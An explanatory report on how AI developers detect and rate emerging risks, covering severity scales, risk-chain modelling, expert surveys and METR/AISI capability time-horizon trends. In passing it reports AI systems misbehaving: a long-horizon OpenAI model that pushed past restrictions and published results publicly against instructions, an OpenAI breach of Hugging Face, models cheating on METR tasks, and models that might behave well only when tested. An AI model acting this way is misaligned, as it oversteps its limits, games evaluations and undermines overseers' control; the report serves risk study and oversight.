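# Early warning of AI risks: how well developers' researchers judge the stage and severity of potential harms

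## What does an early warning of an AI risk consist of?

An early warning of an AI risk is a sign that a harm is becoming possible or likely, which someone recognises while there is still time to prevent or reduce it. Forecasters give similar warnings of storms and floods. In AI, the hazard is usually an ability or tendency of a computer system, such as skill at breaking into networks or a habit of ignoring instructions that get in the way of a task. A general-purpose AI model picks up these properties in training rather than having them written in by hand, and its developers find out what it has learned largely by trying it. Shevlane, Farquhar and colleagues (2023) observed in *Model evaluation for extreme risks* that the most advanced models show new capabilities that their developers often did not foresee.

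Front-line researchers are best placed to notice a risk early because they work directly with the AI system. They train it, test it, monitor it in use, or "red-team" it, which means attacking it on purpose to find its faults. Managers, regulators and outside commentators mostly rely on what these researchers report.

### What front-line researchers see

Before a large training run, staff can study weaker models, some from earlier runs and some built as experiments for the new one. Shevlane and colleagues recommended testing these models for early warning signs, using the results to forecast how the planned model will turn out, and repeating the tests at regular intervals during the run. Almost nobody outside the company can see a model at this point.

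Testing before release is more formal. In 2023 ARC Evals, a team at the non-profit Alignment Research Center, tested whether OpenAI's GPT-4 and Anthropic's Claude could spread and sustain themselves without human help. Outside testers usually have restricted access to a model. Internal researchers have deeper access and know how the developer built it, which is why Shevlane and colleagues wrote that there is "no substitute" for a developer's own testing. Tests run only after safety training may also miss what the underlying model can do.

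Many developers then use the model internally, often for programming and research, before releasing it to the public. Staff watch it do real tasks over hours or days, under conditions that no test designer planned.

After a model's release, its developer can learn from a wider range of uses but sees them less clearly. Users find new applications and new ways of phrasing requests, and some of these bring out abilities that the developer missed. GPT-3, an earlier OpenAI model, had existed for many months before researchers showed that prompting it to reason in steps could improve its performance considerably. Other harms appear only once a different company has built the model into a product, which the original researchers may be unable to observe. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) lists anticipating such downstream consequences early as one of the problems that developers'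 safety teams have yet to solve.

### Stage and severity

A researcher who notices something has to judge how far the risk has developed and how bad it could become. The stage of a risk is its place on a four-step scale:

1. **Argued for.** People have given reasons to expect the harm, but nobody has demonstrated it.
2. **Shown in tests.** A model has displayed the relevant ability or behaviour under controlled conditions.
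3. **Seen in small incidents.** The harm, or a lesser version of it, has happened outside the laboratory.
4. **Causing widespread harm.** Cases are frequent and affect many people.

Severity is how bad the harm would be if it happened. It depends on how many people would be affected, how badly they would be harmed and whether the damage could be reversed. Shevlane and colleagues called a harm "extreme" only if it would cause on the order of tens of thousands of deaths or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage, or would disrupt the social and political order on a comparable scale, such as by starting a war between states.

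The two vary independently. Take an attack with a biological weapon that an AI system helped to make. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) places it among the risks for which evidence is unclear but growing, and that evidence comes mainly from tests and expert argument. It is early and grave. Unreliable answers sit at the other corner. The same document counts reliability problems among the risks with established evidence of harm, yet a chatbot that gives someone the wrong opening hours has done damage that the person can put right in a minute. That risk is widespread and, in most of its instances, mild. (The same fault in a hospital would not be.)

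People easily confuse stage with severity, even when they set out to separate them. *Frontier AI Safety and Governance* (November 2026), a report from the World Internet Conference, which runs an annual technology summit in Wuzhen, China, rates five areas of AI risk separately for evidence and for severity. The separation works well for catastrophic risks, where the report finds limited real-world exposure so far but severe potential consequences. But its severity entry for criminal misuse says that incident numbers are rising rapidly, which is a fact about stage, because fast-growing counts of a small harm do not make each case more severe.

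The World Internet Conference cites a monitor run by the OECD, an intergovernmental economic body, that recorded about 2,700 media-reported AI incidents and hazards for 2024, about 4,600 for 2025, and more than 4,600 for the first eight months of 2026. Software collects these records from news coverage, so part of the growth may reflect more attention from journalists. The counts are good evidence that a kind of harm has reached the third step, but weaker evidence of how fast it is moving to the fourth.

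Experts also disagree about what stage a risk has reached. According to *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy*, some experts think harm from the less settled risks is decades away, while others think society-wide harm could come within months. A risk can also change stage quickly. Loss of control means AI systems acting beyond effective human direction. In mid-2025, the case for this risk rested mostly on argument and tests. By late 2026, it also included real incidents, including one in July 2026 in which OpenAI's systems breached Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models.

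### The parts of a warning

An early warning has five parts: a sign, a judgement of what it means, a forecast of where it leads and how soon, a decision on how to respond, and an action that carries out the decision. The sign can prevent harm only if somebody notices it and the other four parts follow.

An episode in OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) contains all of them. The company had given some staff limited access to a model designed to work alone for very long periods. The sign was behavior that existing tests had not caught. The model kept trying when it met restrictions, and once it published results on a public website although its instructions were to post them only internally. Staff judged that the problem was partly in their own controls, which examined actions one at a time, while the failures arose over long sequences of steps that each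 looked acceptable. They forecast that such failures may have greater consequences as models take on longer tasks, and they decided to pause access. The company's actions then included building new tests from the observed failures, training the model further, and adding a monitor that reviews a whole session and can halt it. OpenAI then restored limited access and reported no serious circumvention in the several weeks since.

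This is the company's own account, and it checked the new safeguards by replaying only a small set of earlier cases. The warning also came partly too late, because outsiders had copied the published results before OpenAI withdrew them. No one was hurt, but the warning sign was itself a small incident, at the third step of the scale. Tests should have caught the behaviour at the second step but missed it.

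UNDRR's *Early warning system*, a definition from the United Nations Office for Disaster Risk Reduction, names four elements: knowledge of the risk, detection and forecasting, communication of the warning, and preparedness to respond. Communication is a separate element because the person who reads the gauge is seldom the person who orders the evacuation. Similarly, a researcher at an AI company who notices a fault may have no authority to stop a launch, so even an excellent test is of little use if its result doesn't reach someone who has that authority. UNDRR adds that failure in one element can cause the whole system to fail.

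### Lead time

Lead time is the interval between a warning and the harm it warns of. It has to be long enough for all the steps that follow the sign. Developers usually try to gain lead time by looking for precursors, which are lesser abilities that they expect a model to acquire before a dangerous one. *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do* (2024) describes how this can fail. The gap between the precursor and the dangerous ability may be shorter than expected, so that the dangerous ability arrives before the next scheduled test. The dangerous ability may also arrive without the precursor ever appearing, which leaves no lead time.

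A little arithmetic shows what has to hold. Suppose a precursor appears *G* months before the dangerous ability, staff test every *T* months, and judging, deciding and acting take them *R* months. In the worst case the precursor appears just after a test. Staff then find it *T* months later, with *G* − *T* months left, and they finish in time only if

*G* − *T* ≥ *R*.

If the gap (*G*) is six months, tests run every three months (*T*) and a response takes two months (*R*), a developer has a month to spare. If the gap is only four months, the developer is a month late. A developer can choose *T* and try to shorten *R*, but *G* depends on a model that does not exist yet. This calculation is somewhat pessimistic, since harm may not follow as soon as an ability appears.

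That last point matters most for misuse, where an outsider first has to get hold of the model. Thorough testing could still catch even a sudden jump in the ability to cause harm through misuse, as *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do* concedes. For misalignment, where the model itself pursues aims its developer did not intend, testing after training may not be enough. One reason, according to Shevlane and colleagues, is that a model that can tell it is being tested could behave well just for the test.

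### The four outcomes

Over time, any warning system produces four kinds of result. The WWRP/WGNE Joint Working Group on Forecast Verification Research, a group of weather scientists linked to the World Meteorological Organization, illustrates them with an invented year of daily rain forecasts. It calls one of them a "correct negative", which means the same as "correct silence".

| | It rained | It stayed dry |
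|---|---|---|
| **Rain forecast** | Hit: 82 days | False alarm: 38 days |
| **No rain forecast** | Miss: 23 days | Correct silence: 222 days |

The forecaster was right on 83% of days, but a forecaster who never predicted rain would have been right on 71%. Two other figures are more informative: the forecaster predicted rain on 78% of the days when it rained, and 32% of the rain forecasts were wrong. For a rare event, the overall percentage is nearly useless, because someone who never predicts the event will almost always be right.

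Warnings need separate scores for false alarms, missed events and lead time, because a good record on one can hide a poor record on the others. The Commerce Department inspector general's *Independent Evaluation of the National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration's National Weather Service* (2025) reports that US tornado warnings met their goal for false alarms in nine of the last twelve years but consistently fell short of their goals for detection and lead time.

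AI warnings are harder to score than rain forecasts. A forecast doesn't affect whether it rains, but a warning may lead a developer to fix a model and so prevent the harm that would have proved the warning right. To outsiders, the correct warning then looks like a false alarm. A rain forecast also covers a fixed period, while a warning that AI will help someone build a weapon has no deadline unless its author sets one. Without a deadline, people can keep disagreeing about whether the warning is false or just early.

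### How the idea entered AI practice

In May 2023, Shevlane and colleagues proposed a warning system of this kind for AI developers. The 21 authors included staff of Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic, three of the leading developers, along with academics and researchers at non-profit institutes. *An early warning system for novel AI risks* (Shevlane, 2023), a post for Google DeepMind, presented the proposal under the name still used for it. Some testing for dangerous abilities, including ARC Evals' work, had already begun. The May 2023 paper added a plan for connecting test results to decisions.

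The plan has two kinds of test. Dangerous-capability evaluations measure what a model could do in nine areas, including cyber-attack, deception, manipulation and acquiring weapons. Alignment evaluations measure whether the model is inclined to use such abilities harmfully. Under a deliberately cautious rule, a model counts as highly dangerous if its abilities would be enough to cause extreme harm, assuming that someone misuses it or that it is misaligned. After a bad result, the developer should delay or pause training, find the cause, change the method, or settle for a weaker model. Testing continues after release because use reveals behaviour that nobody anticipated.

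Shevlane and colleagues acknowledged that testing models can miss risks. Some abilities emerge only at large scale, so tests of smaller models don't reveal them, and nobody can list every route to disaster in advance. The paper also left out harms that depend mainly on how AI interacts with society and the economy, because tests of a model reveal little about those, and warned that developers might trust good results too much.

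Governments and companies quickly adopted the idea. The UK government's *Emerging processes for frontier AI safety* (2023) described risk assessment throughout a model's life and lower "buffer" thresholds that trigger action before a model reaches the most worrying level. It also advised against relying on predefined tests alone, and named unexpected observations and expert forecasts as further evidence. A researcher's observation of something odd can therefore count as evidence before anyone can score it. Several developers have since published their own frameworks. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), most concentrate on chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, cyber-attack and autonomous behaviour. One framework, quoted in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), includes an "alert threshold" meant to be triggered before a model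 reaches a dangerous level.

### Sorting risks by urgency and consequence

Warnings that get this far still have to be ranked, because staff and money are limited. The World Internet Conference offers a way to do this. Zeng Yi, of Renmin University of China and the Beijing Institute of AI Safety and Governance, and Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, of the University of Cambridge, co-lead its programme, whose contributors include many Chinese technology companies. The conference has official weight in China, where Premier Li Qiang opened its 2026 summit (The Standard, *Premier Li urges 'people-centric' AI at Wuzhen summit amid tech breakthroughs*, 2026).

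The scheme has two dimensions, urgency and potential consequences. Urgency depends on how much harm is already occurring, how fast it is spreading and how long intervention remains possible. Potential consequences depend on the harm's reach, duration and reversibility, so this dimension is close to severity as defined above. Combining the two dimensions gives four situations.

| Urgency | Potential consequences | Priority | Typical measures |
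|---|---|---|---|
| High | Relatively localised | Rapid response | Reporting, coordination among platforms, alerts and remedies for people affected |
| Lower, with a longer window | Widespread, building up gradually | Long-term monitoring | Tracking effects by group and occupation; adjusting training, job support and teaching |
| High | Widespread and hard to reverse | Safeguards before release | Dangerous-capability tests, red-teaming, restricted or postponed release, means of human takeover and rollback |
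| Lower | Localised and easy to correct | Routine management | Quality control, human review, user feedback, periodic reassessment |

Fraud with cloned voices fits the top row, since each case is limited but the method is easy to copy. The second row suits effects that would not raise an alarm in any single case. The World Internet Conference cites a mathematics experiment with nearly 1,000 high-school students, in which those who had practised with an AI tutor that could give them answers did better while they had it, then scored about 17% lower in examinations than students who had never used one.

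The writing group assigns individual situations to the rows, rather than whole risk areas, and expects situations to move between rows. A sharp increase in use, entry into a high-stakes setting or a cluster of similar incidents should prompt reassessment of a situation previously considered routine. All placements are qualitative, with no numerical thresholds.

The scheme is weakest on risks that are grave but seem distant. The full version prioritizes safeguards before release when urgency and consequences are both high. The executive summary drops the urgency condition and recommends testing before release wherever consequences may be widespread and hard to reverse. The summary's version is safer for early warning because urgency is partly a guess about how much time remains to act. A researcher who overestimates that time would put a catastrophic risk under long-term monitoring, where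 the first clear evidence might be the harm itself. Both versions also require estimating the consequences of events that have never happened, and *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* lists even identifying such events systematically as an unsolved problem.

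## How can severity be estimated before any harm has happened?

The main method of estimating severity in advance is to trace the steps that lead from an AI system to a harm. The analyst estimates the chance of each step, multiplies the chances together and estimates the loss that would result. AI researchers borrowed the method from nuclear power and other hazardous industries. Even when an attack has never taken place, some of its steps have happened many times. Criminals often get into company networks, for instance, so there is some record of how they do it and how often they succeed.

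### Splitting a harm into links

Murray, Barrett and colleagues (2025), in *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling*, set out a detailed version for AI. They calculate risk as a product of three terms:

risk = how often someone starts the chain × chance that the whole chain succeeds × harm if it does

Severity is the last term, and the first two show how much weight to give it.

The analyst first picks a scenario, which for a cyber-attack means an attacker, a target and a method. Existing lists of each give about 560 combinations, so Murray and colleagues model only a few that they consider representative. The analyst then lists the steps that must all succeed, splitting them until an expert could estimate the probability that each step succeeds if the earlier ones have. The analyst estimates these probabilities for attackers without AI, mostly from historical rates and incident reports,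 and then again for attackers with it.

The second set is harder to estimate because there are few records, so Murray and colleagues use test results instead. They show specialists a task from a benchmark, a standard set of test problems, and ask how likely a criminal group would be to complete a given step if its AI model could solve that task but nothing harder. The answers for about five tasks of increasing difficulty form a curve, which analysts can use to estimate the probability for any later model from its score. The specialists answer alone, discuss their answers and then revise them. They give a best guess and the lowest and highest plausible values, and a computer draws repeatedly from these ranges to produce a spread of possible totals.

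### A worked example

Suppose criminals want to black out a city by attacking its electricity company. Every number in this table is invented.

| | Without AI | With AI |
|---|---|---|
| Attempts per year | 100 | 200 |
| Chance of entering the office network | 20% | 40% |
| Chance of crossing from there into the control system | 2% | 5% |
| Chance of causing a blackout before engineers step in | 4% | 4% |
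| **Expected blackouts per year** | **0.016** | **0.16** |
| Average loss per blackout | $100 million | $100 million |
| **Expected loss per year** | **$1.6 million** | **$16 million** |

With AI, the calculation is 200 × 0.40 × 0.05 × 0.04 = 0.16, or about one blackout every six years. The expected loss is ten times higher, even though AI has not raised any single number by more than two and a half times.

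Errors multiply in the same way. Suppose the analyst set the last two chances in the AI column ten times too low, and they are really 50% and 40%. The true expected loss is then $1.6 billion a year, from 16 blackouts, which is a hundred times the estimate. If both chances are ten times too high, the true loss is $160,000.

Errors in opposite directions would cancel. If the two errors were unrelated and each was typically tenfold, the product would typically be off by a factor of about 26 (10 to the power √2). But one person's errors are often related, because someone who overrates AI's usefulness to criminals will probably do so at every link. Murray and colleagues allow for this by taking all the numbers in each simulated draw from the same expert.

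The comparison between the columns is more reliable than either total. If the 4% in the last link is wrong by the same factor in both columns, the expected loss still rises tenfold from one to the other.

Some omissions make the estimate too low. For example, an attacker who bribes a control-room engineer can skip the first two links in the chain, but the table doesn't include that route. Risk analysts can add a term for routes they haven't listed, but Murray and colleagues set theirs to zero for simplicity. Splitting a chain into more steps makes each question easier to answer but misses more of these routes. Murray and colleagues also leave out the likelihood that more criminals will try once attacks start to work.

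To check their reviewers, Murray and colleagues secretly falsified three of the twelve probabilities they sent to a cybersecurity expert, along with the reasons given for those three. The expert objected to all three. This is encouraging, but the check involved only one expert, and spotting a planted error is easier than knowing the right value.

Front-line researchers know far more about some rows of such a table than others. They can test how much a model helps someone move through a network, but they have no special knowledge of how many gangs want to attack a power company or how fast its engineers react. *Risk Tiers* (Caputo, Campos and colleagues, 2025), a memo from an expert meeting at Oxford, suggests that government AI institutes should supply developers with this kind of information.

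The full procedure can also take specialists up to a month of part-time work for one risk model, which is too long for a researcher who has to judge a surprising test result within a week. A rough chain of steps is still useful because it shows which abilities to test for. *Mapping AI Benchmark Data to Quantitative Risk Estimates Through Expert Elicitation* (2025) gives the example of a step that attackers rarely manage without AI. If a model starts to succeed at that step, the whole risk may change.

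### What an average hides

The $100 million loss per blackout in the example is an average, and very different sets of events could produce it. Suppose 99 blackouts in 100 cost $20 million each, and the hundredth costs $8 billion because it destroys equipment that takes months to replace. The average is still about $100 million, but four-fifths of it comes from that one blackout. An analyst with records of 50 blackouts would have a 60% chance of finding no $8 billion blackout among them, and would then estimate the average at $20 million.

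Murray and colleagues acknowledge a related weakness in their method. Their experts' ranges reflect uncertainty about the average loss, not the variation between one attack and the next. The method probably understates the risk where a few attacks do most of the damage, and they recommend modelling extreme losses separately. Reporting the chance of exceeding a stated loss also helps. In the example, "an expected loss of $16 million a year" would become "a chance of about 1 in 600 each year of losing $8 billion", which readers are much less likely to dismiss.

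Money is a poor measure of some harms because an expected loss in dollars doesn't show whether people can reverse the damage. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* adds that discrimination and human rights violations are hard to measure even with rough scores.

### Ranges, scenarios and tiers

When estimates are uncertain, the smallest adjustment is to state them less precisely. *Applications of Risk Science to AI Fairness Evaluation* (2026) recommends giving a range, such as 25% to 50% instead of 40%, and saying how strong the knowledge behind it is. Otherwise readers can't tell a figure based on ten years of incident reports from a guess.

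A coarser option is to sort risks into bands. *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management* (2025) describes a scheme by Wisakanto and colleagues with six levels of severity, from marginal to globally catastrophic, and nine of likelihood. If each likelihood band covers a factor of ten, a hundredfold error in likelihood shifts a risk by two bands. That is still a serious mistake, but readers will not have taken the original estimate as precise.

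Analysts can also trace how a harm might happen without assigning numbers. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) does this with flowcharts that run from a hazard through an event to its consequences. A flowchart shows where a safeguard could interrupt the sequence, and critics can dispute any link in it. However, it gives little help in deciding which of two serious risks should get more funding.

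None of this helps with a chain of events that nobody has thought of. *Dark Speculation* (Carpenter, Ezell and colleagues, 2025) treats this as the central difficulty with AI and borrows a remedy from terrorism insurance. In 2024 the US Terrorism Risk Insurance Program asked insurers to price an imaginary car bomb that spread radioactive caesium from a particular street corner in Atlanta, with the wind speed and direction specified. The paper proposes that one team write AI catastrophes in similar detail, that a separate team of underwriters estimate their probability and cost, and that both repeat the exercise regularly. Carpenter and colleagues expect the detail to restrain both exaggerated fears and complacency.

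The support for this claim is a mathematical model, not a trial. Insurers pricing the Atlanta bomb knew which buildings they covered and what those were worth, but underwriters would know much less about the losses from an AI system that escaped its developer's control.

A risk tier is a category of expected harm for which a developer has decided in advance how to respond, from adding safeguards to halting development. Caputo and colleagues illustrate tiers with a grid of likelihood and severity in which a 1% chance of serious harm might be acceptable and a 5% chance unacceptable. For minor harm, the limit might fall between 85% and 95%. They would define tiers numerically wherever possible, and they think cybersecurity is suited to this because it has established methods and a system for reporting incidents.

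For risks whose error bars are "unacceptably large", Caputo and colleagues would define tiers by scenarios. The top tier is a chosen disaster happening in full, and the lower tiers are partial versions of it. If that is also impossible, they would base the tiers on what the model can do.

Scenario tiers give early warning only if smaller versions of a harm happen first. Caputo and colleagues expect this in cybersecurity, where attackers with AI will probably exploit weak systems before well-defended ones. An engineered pandemic might happen without a smaller one before it, in which case the tiers would give no early warning.

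### The 2026 Delphi study

Researchers can also ask experts about the outcome directly, without working through the chain. For *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026) asked 272 experts from 37 countries about 24 areas of AI risk. They used the Delphi method, in which experts answer anonymously, read one another's answers and reasons, and may then change their own. The three rounds took place in September, October and November 2025, and 214 experts completed all of them.

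Each expert rated only the areas they knew. For each area, they divided 100 percentage points among five levels of harm, from negligible to catastrophic, for the five years to late 2030. Catastrophic harm meant, for example, more than 1 million deaths, more than $100 billion in financial losses, or less tangible damage on a similar scale, such as a global collapse of democracy.

The experts estimated the chance of catastrophe under two scenarios. "Business as usual" assumed that companies and governments would keep their existing practices and add no new safeguards against AI risks. "Pragmatic mitigations" assumed reasonable, cost-effective efforts to reduce those risks. Under business as usual, the average chance of catastrophe was at least 10% in 18 of the 24 areas. With mitigations, no area fell below 5%, and five stayed above 10%: dangerous capabilities, weapons and cyberattacks, environmental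 harm, inequality and unemployment, and the centralisation of power.

| Risk area | Chance of catastrophe, business as usual | With pragmatic mitigations |
|---|---|---|
| Dangerous capabilities | 21.5% | 12% |
| Weapons and cyberattacks | 21.0% | 12% |
| Centralisation of power | 18.0% | 11% |
| Competitive dynamics (developers or states racing each other) | 16.6% | 7% |

These numbers depend heavily on the threshold the researchers chose. A million deaths and a $100 billion loss are equally bad only if a life is worth $100,000, so an expert who pictured a financial crash was judging against a much lower threshold than one who pictured a pandemic. Saeri and colleagues first set the financial threshold at $10 billion, but raised it after a pilot because some of the risks already cause more damage than that every year. They warn that small changes to the scale could move individual areas across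 the 10% mark, which they chose only as a reference point.

The estimates for different areas also can't be added up, because the areas overlap. An AI system that helps to make a biological weapon, for example, could count under both dangerous capabilities and weapons. Treating 18 risks of 10% as independent would give an 85% chance of at least one catastrophe in five years, a claim the experts did not make. GlobeNewswire's *International AI experts warn of potentially catastrophic risks from AI* (2026), the press release for the study, repeats the researchers' warning against combining the figures.

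Saeri and colleagues recruited their panel partly through an open form, and they note that people who volunteer for such surveys may be more concerned about AI than other experts. Specialists also tend to give extreme outcomes higher probabilities than practised forecasters do. The estimates for some areas rest on few answers. For example, only 34 people claimed expertise in environmental harm.

Of the 227 panel members who reported an employer, only nine (4%) worked at a frontier AI company, meaning one that builds the most advanced models. An early warning would start at these companies, but nine people are too few to show whether their researchers see these risks differently.

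The study is good evidence of what people who work on AI risk believed in late 2025. They disagreed most about how likely the very worst outcomes were, and they expected ordinary precautions to help by about eight to ten percentage points for several of the gravest risks. The study can't show how often catastrophes will happen, and Saeri and colleagues call its figures a summary of belief. The ranking is also imprecise at the top, where the first five areas have average severity scores between 3.44 and 3.49 out of 5.

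### The dispute over quantified risk models

Neil Thompson of MIT, who co-wrote the study, said in the press release that nuclear power and aviation would treat risks at this level as intolerable. That is true, but he is comparing a survey of opinion with an engineering standard. The US Federal Aviation Administration requires that failures that would prevent an aircraft from flying and landing safely occur less than once in a billion flight hours. Murray and colleagues convert this to one failure in 114,155 years of continuous flying.

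Caputo and colleagues want AI to move towards quantitative standards, partly because people can discover when a numerical estimate is wrong. If a model of cyber risk predicts ten times as much damage and the yearly totals don't change, the modellers have to find the mistake. A prediction that damage will rise "significantly" is compatible with almost any result. Numbers also show where two experts disagree, which may be over a single step in the estimate. Caputo and colleagues add that a capability test alone shows that an AI model can do something hazardous, but not how much harm to expect from it.

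Carpenter and colleagues doubt that the comparison with older fields holds. Doctors assessing a new drug already know what liver damage looks like and how serious it is, so they need to find out how often the drug causes it. Many of the harms AI could cause have not been identified, so no one can estimate their probability. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* warns that numerical scores can create a false sense of precision, particularly when people use them to compare different kinds of risk or allocate funding. It also notes the lack of historical data on loss of control. The Hugging Face breach of July 2026 has since provided one real case, which is not enough to estimate how often such incidents will happen.

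The two camps partly agree. Murray and colleagues concede that they have little data on actual harm to check their models against, and they don't claim that their method suits diffuse risks such as job market disruption. Carpenter and colleagues also want numbers, once someone has described the events. The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI allows either approach, so an estimate can be a word such as "moderate", a grid or a probability distribution.

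People still disagree about whether an estimate that may be wrong a hundredfold is better than none. The answer depends on how the estimate is used. In the blackout example, the true loss might lie anywhere from $160,000 to $1.6 billion a year. That is precise enough for a regulator that tolerates losses of up to $10 billion, because the whole range falls below the limit, but almost useless to one with a limit of $10 million, which falls inside the range. Anyone who puts a model in the "unacceptable" tier without giving a number has still made an unstated judgement about likelihood.

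Quantified models are most justified in cybersecurity, where researchers can use each year's incidents to correct the previous year's estimates. For loss of control, almost every step in such a model would be a guess, and multiplying the guesses would make the result look more precise than the evidence allows. A written scenario that gives wide ranges and states plainly how little evidence supports them is a better way to estimate severity there, at least until there are enough incidents to test a number against.

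## How much notice can trends and small samples give?

A risk that is small today can grow in two ways. Next year's model may be capable of something this year's model fails at. Or the model may stay the same while far more people use it, so that a failure too rare to show up in testing starts to happen every day. To estimate how much notice they have, developers project capability trends forward in time, and use small samples to predict how often rare failures will happen across a much larger number of uses.

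### From a trend to a date

Suppose a measure of ability doubles every *d* months and now stands at level *L*. After *t* months it will stand at *L* × 2^(*t*/*d*). If the ability becomes dangerous at level *D*, setting the two equal and solving for *t* gives the time left:

lead time = doubling time × log₂(danger level ÷ present level)

The logarithm is the number of doublings left before the danger level is reached. If that level is 16 times the present one, four doublings remain. They would take 32 months at a doubling time of 8 months, and about 19 months at a doubling time of 4.7 months.

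An error in the danger level affects the estimated lead time less than one might expect. Setting the level at twice its true value adds one doubling time to the estimate, and setting it at ten times adds 3.3. An error in the doubling time changes the whole lead time in proportion, so the growth rate is the most important number when the danger is distant. When only one doubling remains, a twofold error in the present level or the danger level can leave no notice at all.

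### The UK institute's revised trend

The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) tracks this kind of trend for hacking. It measures a model's time horizon, meaning the length of the tasks the model can complete at a stated success rate, where length is the time a skilled person would need. The tasks involve finding and exploiting weaknesses in small, self-contained systems. For example, AISI estimated that Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 would succeed 80% of the time at tasks that take a human expert 16 minutes.

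In November 2025, AISI estimated that this horizon was doubling every 8 months. In February 2026, it revised the figure to 4.7 months for the period since late 2024. In May 2026, AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reported that two new models, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5, had substantially exceeded both trends. AISI could not tell whether these results were an isolated jump or the start of a faster trend.

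Sonnet 4.5, which was public by the end of September 2025, had a 16-minute horizon. Four doublings would raise that to a little over four hours. A planner starting from that model would have expected a four-hour horizon in May 2028 on the 8-month trend, or in April 2027 on the 4.7-month trend. By May 2026, however, Mythos Preview was completing all six of the tasks that AISI rated at over eight hours, on every attempt. Six tasks are a small sample, and AISI has few human timings for them, but the actual notice seems to have been under eight months.

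AISI had checked whether its February estimate depended on any one model by leaving out each in turn, and the doubling time stayed between 4.1 and 5.0 months. This range shows only that the existing results agreed with one another. It is not a margin of error for future results, and AISI describes the fitted curve as "not a future prediction".

The present level is uncertain too, because AISI limits each attempt to 2.5 million tokens, the word fragments that models read and write. The limit keeps results comparable over time, and without it, recent models succeed so often that AISI cannot calculate a horizon. An attacker with more money would not face this limit, and in AISI's simulated company networks, performance was probably still improving at 100 million tokens. If a larger budget quadrupled the horizon, a planner using the figure measured under the limit would overestimate the lead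 time by two doublings, or more than nine months on the February trend.

### How METR measures a time horizon

The best-known time horizons come from METR, the non-profit that grew out of ARC Evals. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes the procedure:

1. Staff assemble over a hundred tasks, mainly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, with results that a program can check.
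2. Skilled professionals, with about five years' experience on average, attempt most of the tasks. METR takes the geometric mean of the successful times as each task's length, and uses estimates where it has no reliable timing.
3. The model attempts each task six times, using software that lets it run commands and other tools. Staff look for runs in which the model cheated and rescore them.
4. Analysts fit a curve that relates the model's chance of success to the length of the task.
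5. The length at which the curve crosses 50% is the 50% time horizon. They find the 80% horizon in the same way.

The curve is logistic, and Epoch AI's *METR Time Horizons* specifies that it uses the logarithm of the human time. In symbols, a model with a 50% horizon of *h* has a chance of success on a task of length *t* of

1 ÷ (1 + (*t*/*h*)^*b*)

where *b* sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. If *b* is 1 and *h* is four hours, the 80% horizon is one hour. A developer worried about an attack that has to work reliably should therefore look at a much shorter horizon than the headline figure.

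The two hours in a two-hour horizon are the time people need for a task, and models usually finish the tasks they can do several times faster. A model with that horizon doesn't have an even chance on every two-hour task. GPT-5, whose horizon was about 2 hours 17 minutes, always succeeded at about a third of the tasks of 90 minutes to three hours, always failed at another third, and had mixed results on the rest. The human times are also those of someone new to the project, such as a freelancer, because the people METR hires know no more about the task than the model does.

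Reanalyses of METR's data suggest that the rate of growth is more trustworthy than the time horizons. In a LessWrong post, *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026) added the uncertainty in the human times to the calculation, and doubling times changed by less than 10% in every variation. But a systematic error as large as the typical difference between two human testers would raise or lower the horizons by a factor of 2.3, or 1.2 doublings. AISI calculated a doubling time of 4.2 months from METR's 80% horizons since late 2024. At that rate, the error would shift a warning by about five months.

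The doublings may not be equally hard, either. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, compared how long 228 tasks take people with how difficult they were for 26 AI systems. Among tasks that take people between 2 and 30 minutes, longer ones were hardly more difficult for the systems. Going from 3 minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. A trend measured over this easier range could overstate how fast later progress will be and lead to a warning too early.

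### Tests that end too soon

Analysts can place the curve only if the model fails some tasks. If it solves nearly all the longest ones, horizons of 20 hours and 200 hours fit the results almost equally well. In May 2026, METR added a result for Mythos Preview and, on the same day, a notice that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with its current tasks.

Lee (2026), in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*, reported that METR's interval for Claude Opus 4.6 ran from 5 to 66 hours, a range of 3.7 doublings. At 4.2 months per doubling, uncertainty about where the model stands today would move the forecast date by more than 15 months, even if everyone agreed on the danger level and the rate of growth.

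AISI's longest cyber task takes 12 hours. If the dangerous ability corresponds to a 100-hour task, the test cannot measure the last three doublings in task length before a model reaches it. Staff would know that the model had passed 12 hours, but not whether it had reached 15 or 90.

METR has since lengthened its tests. The full title of its November 2026 update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), adds that these capabilities "are getting harder to measure". According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which summarises a report in MIT Technology Review, some of the new tasks would take people far longer than the old ones, and some abilities were still improving exponentially.

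Adding longer tasks lets a test measure more capable models, but calibrating each task takes a lot of human time. A single human attempt at a 100-hour task takes two and a half working weeks, and one attempt is a poor guide to how long the task usually takes. Testing also shortens the notice, because METR needs at least one or two weeks to evaluate a model. It doesn't evaluate every important release.

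### Test tasks and real work

Time-horizon tests tend to use tasks that a program can mark. METR's November update included tasks that need more judgement, and models did worse on them. For example, models had to design new tests of AI systems, and METR's staff found none of the designs useful, according to Newsroom America.

A developer's internal figures are also lower than the test-based horizons. In November 2026, OpenAI's *Research acceleration* estimated how often the company's agents (models that carry out a series of actions on their own) completed real research tasks without help.

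| Human work needed | March 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 to 4 hours | 23% | 46% |
| 4 to 8 hours | 13% | 35% |

By October, agents still failed slightly more than half of the two-to-four-hour tasks. On METR's tests, even the low end of the interval for Opus 4.6, a model from February, was five hours. The gap is large, though the comparison is rough because the models and tasks differ.

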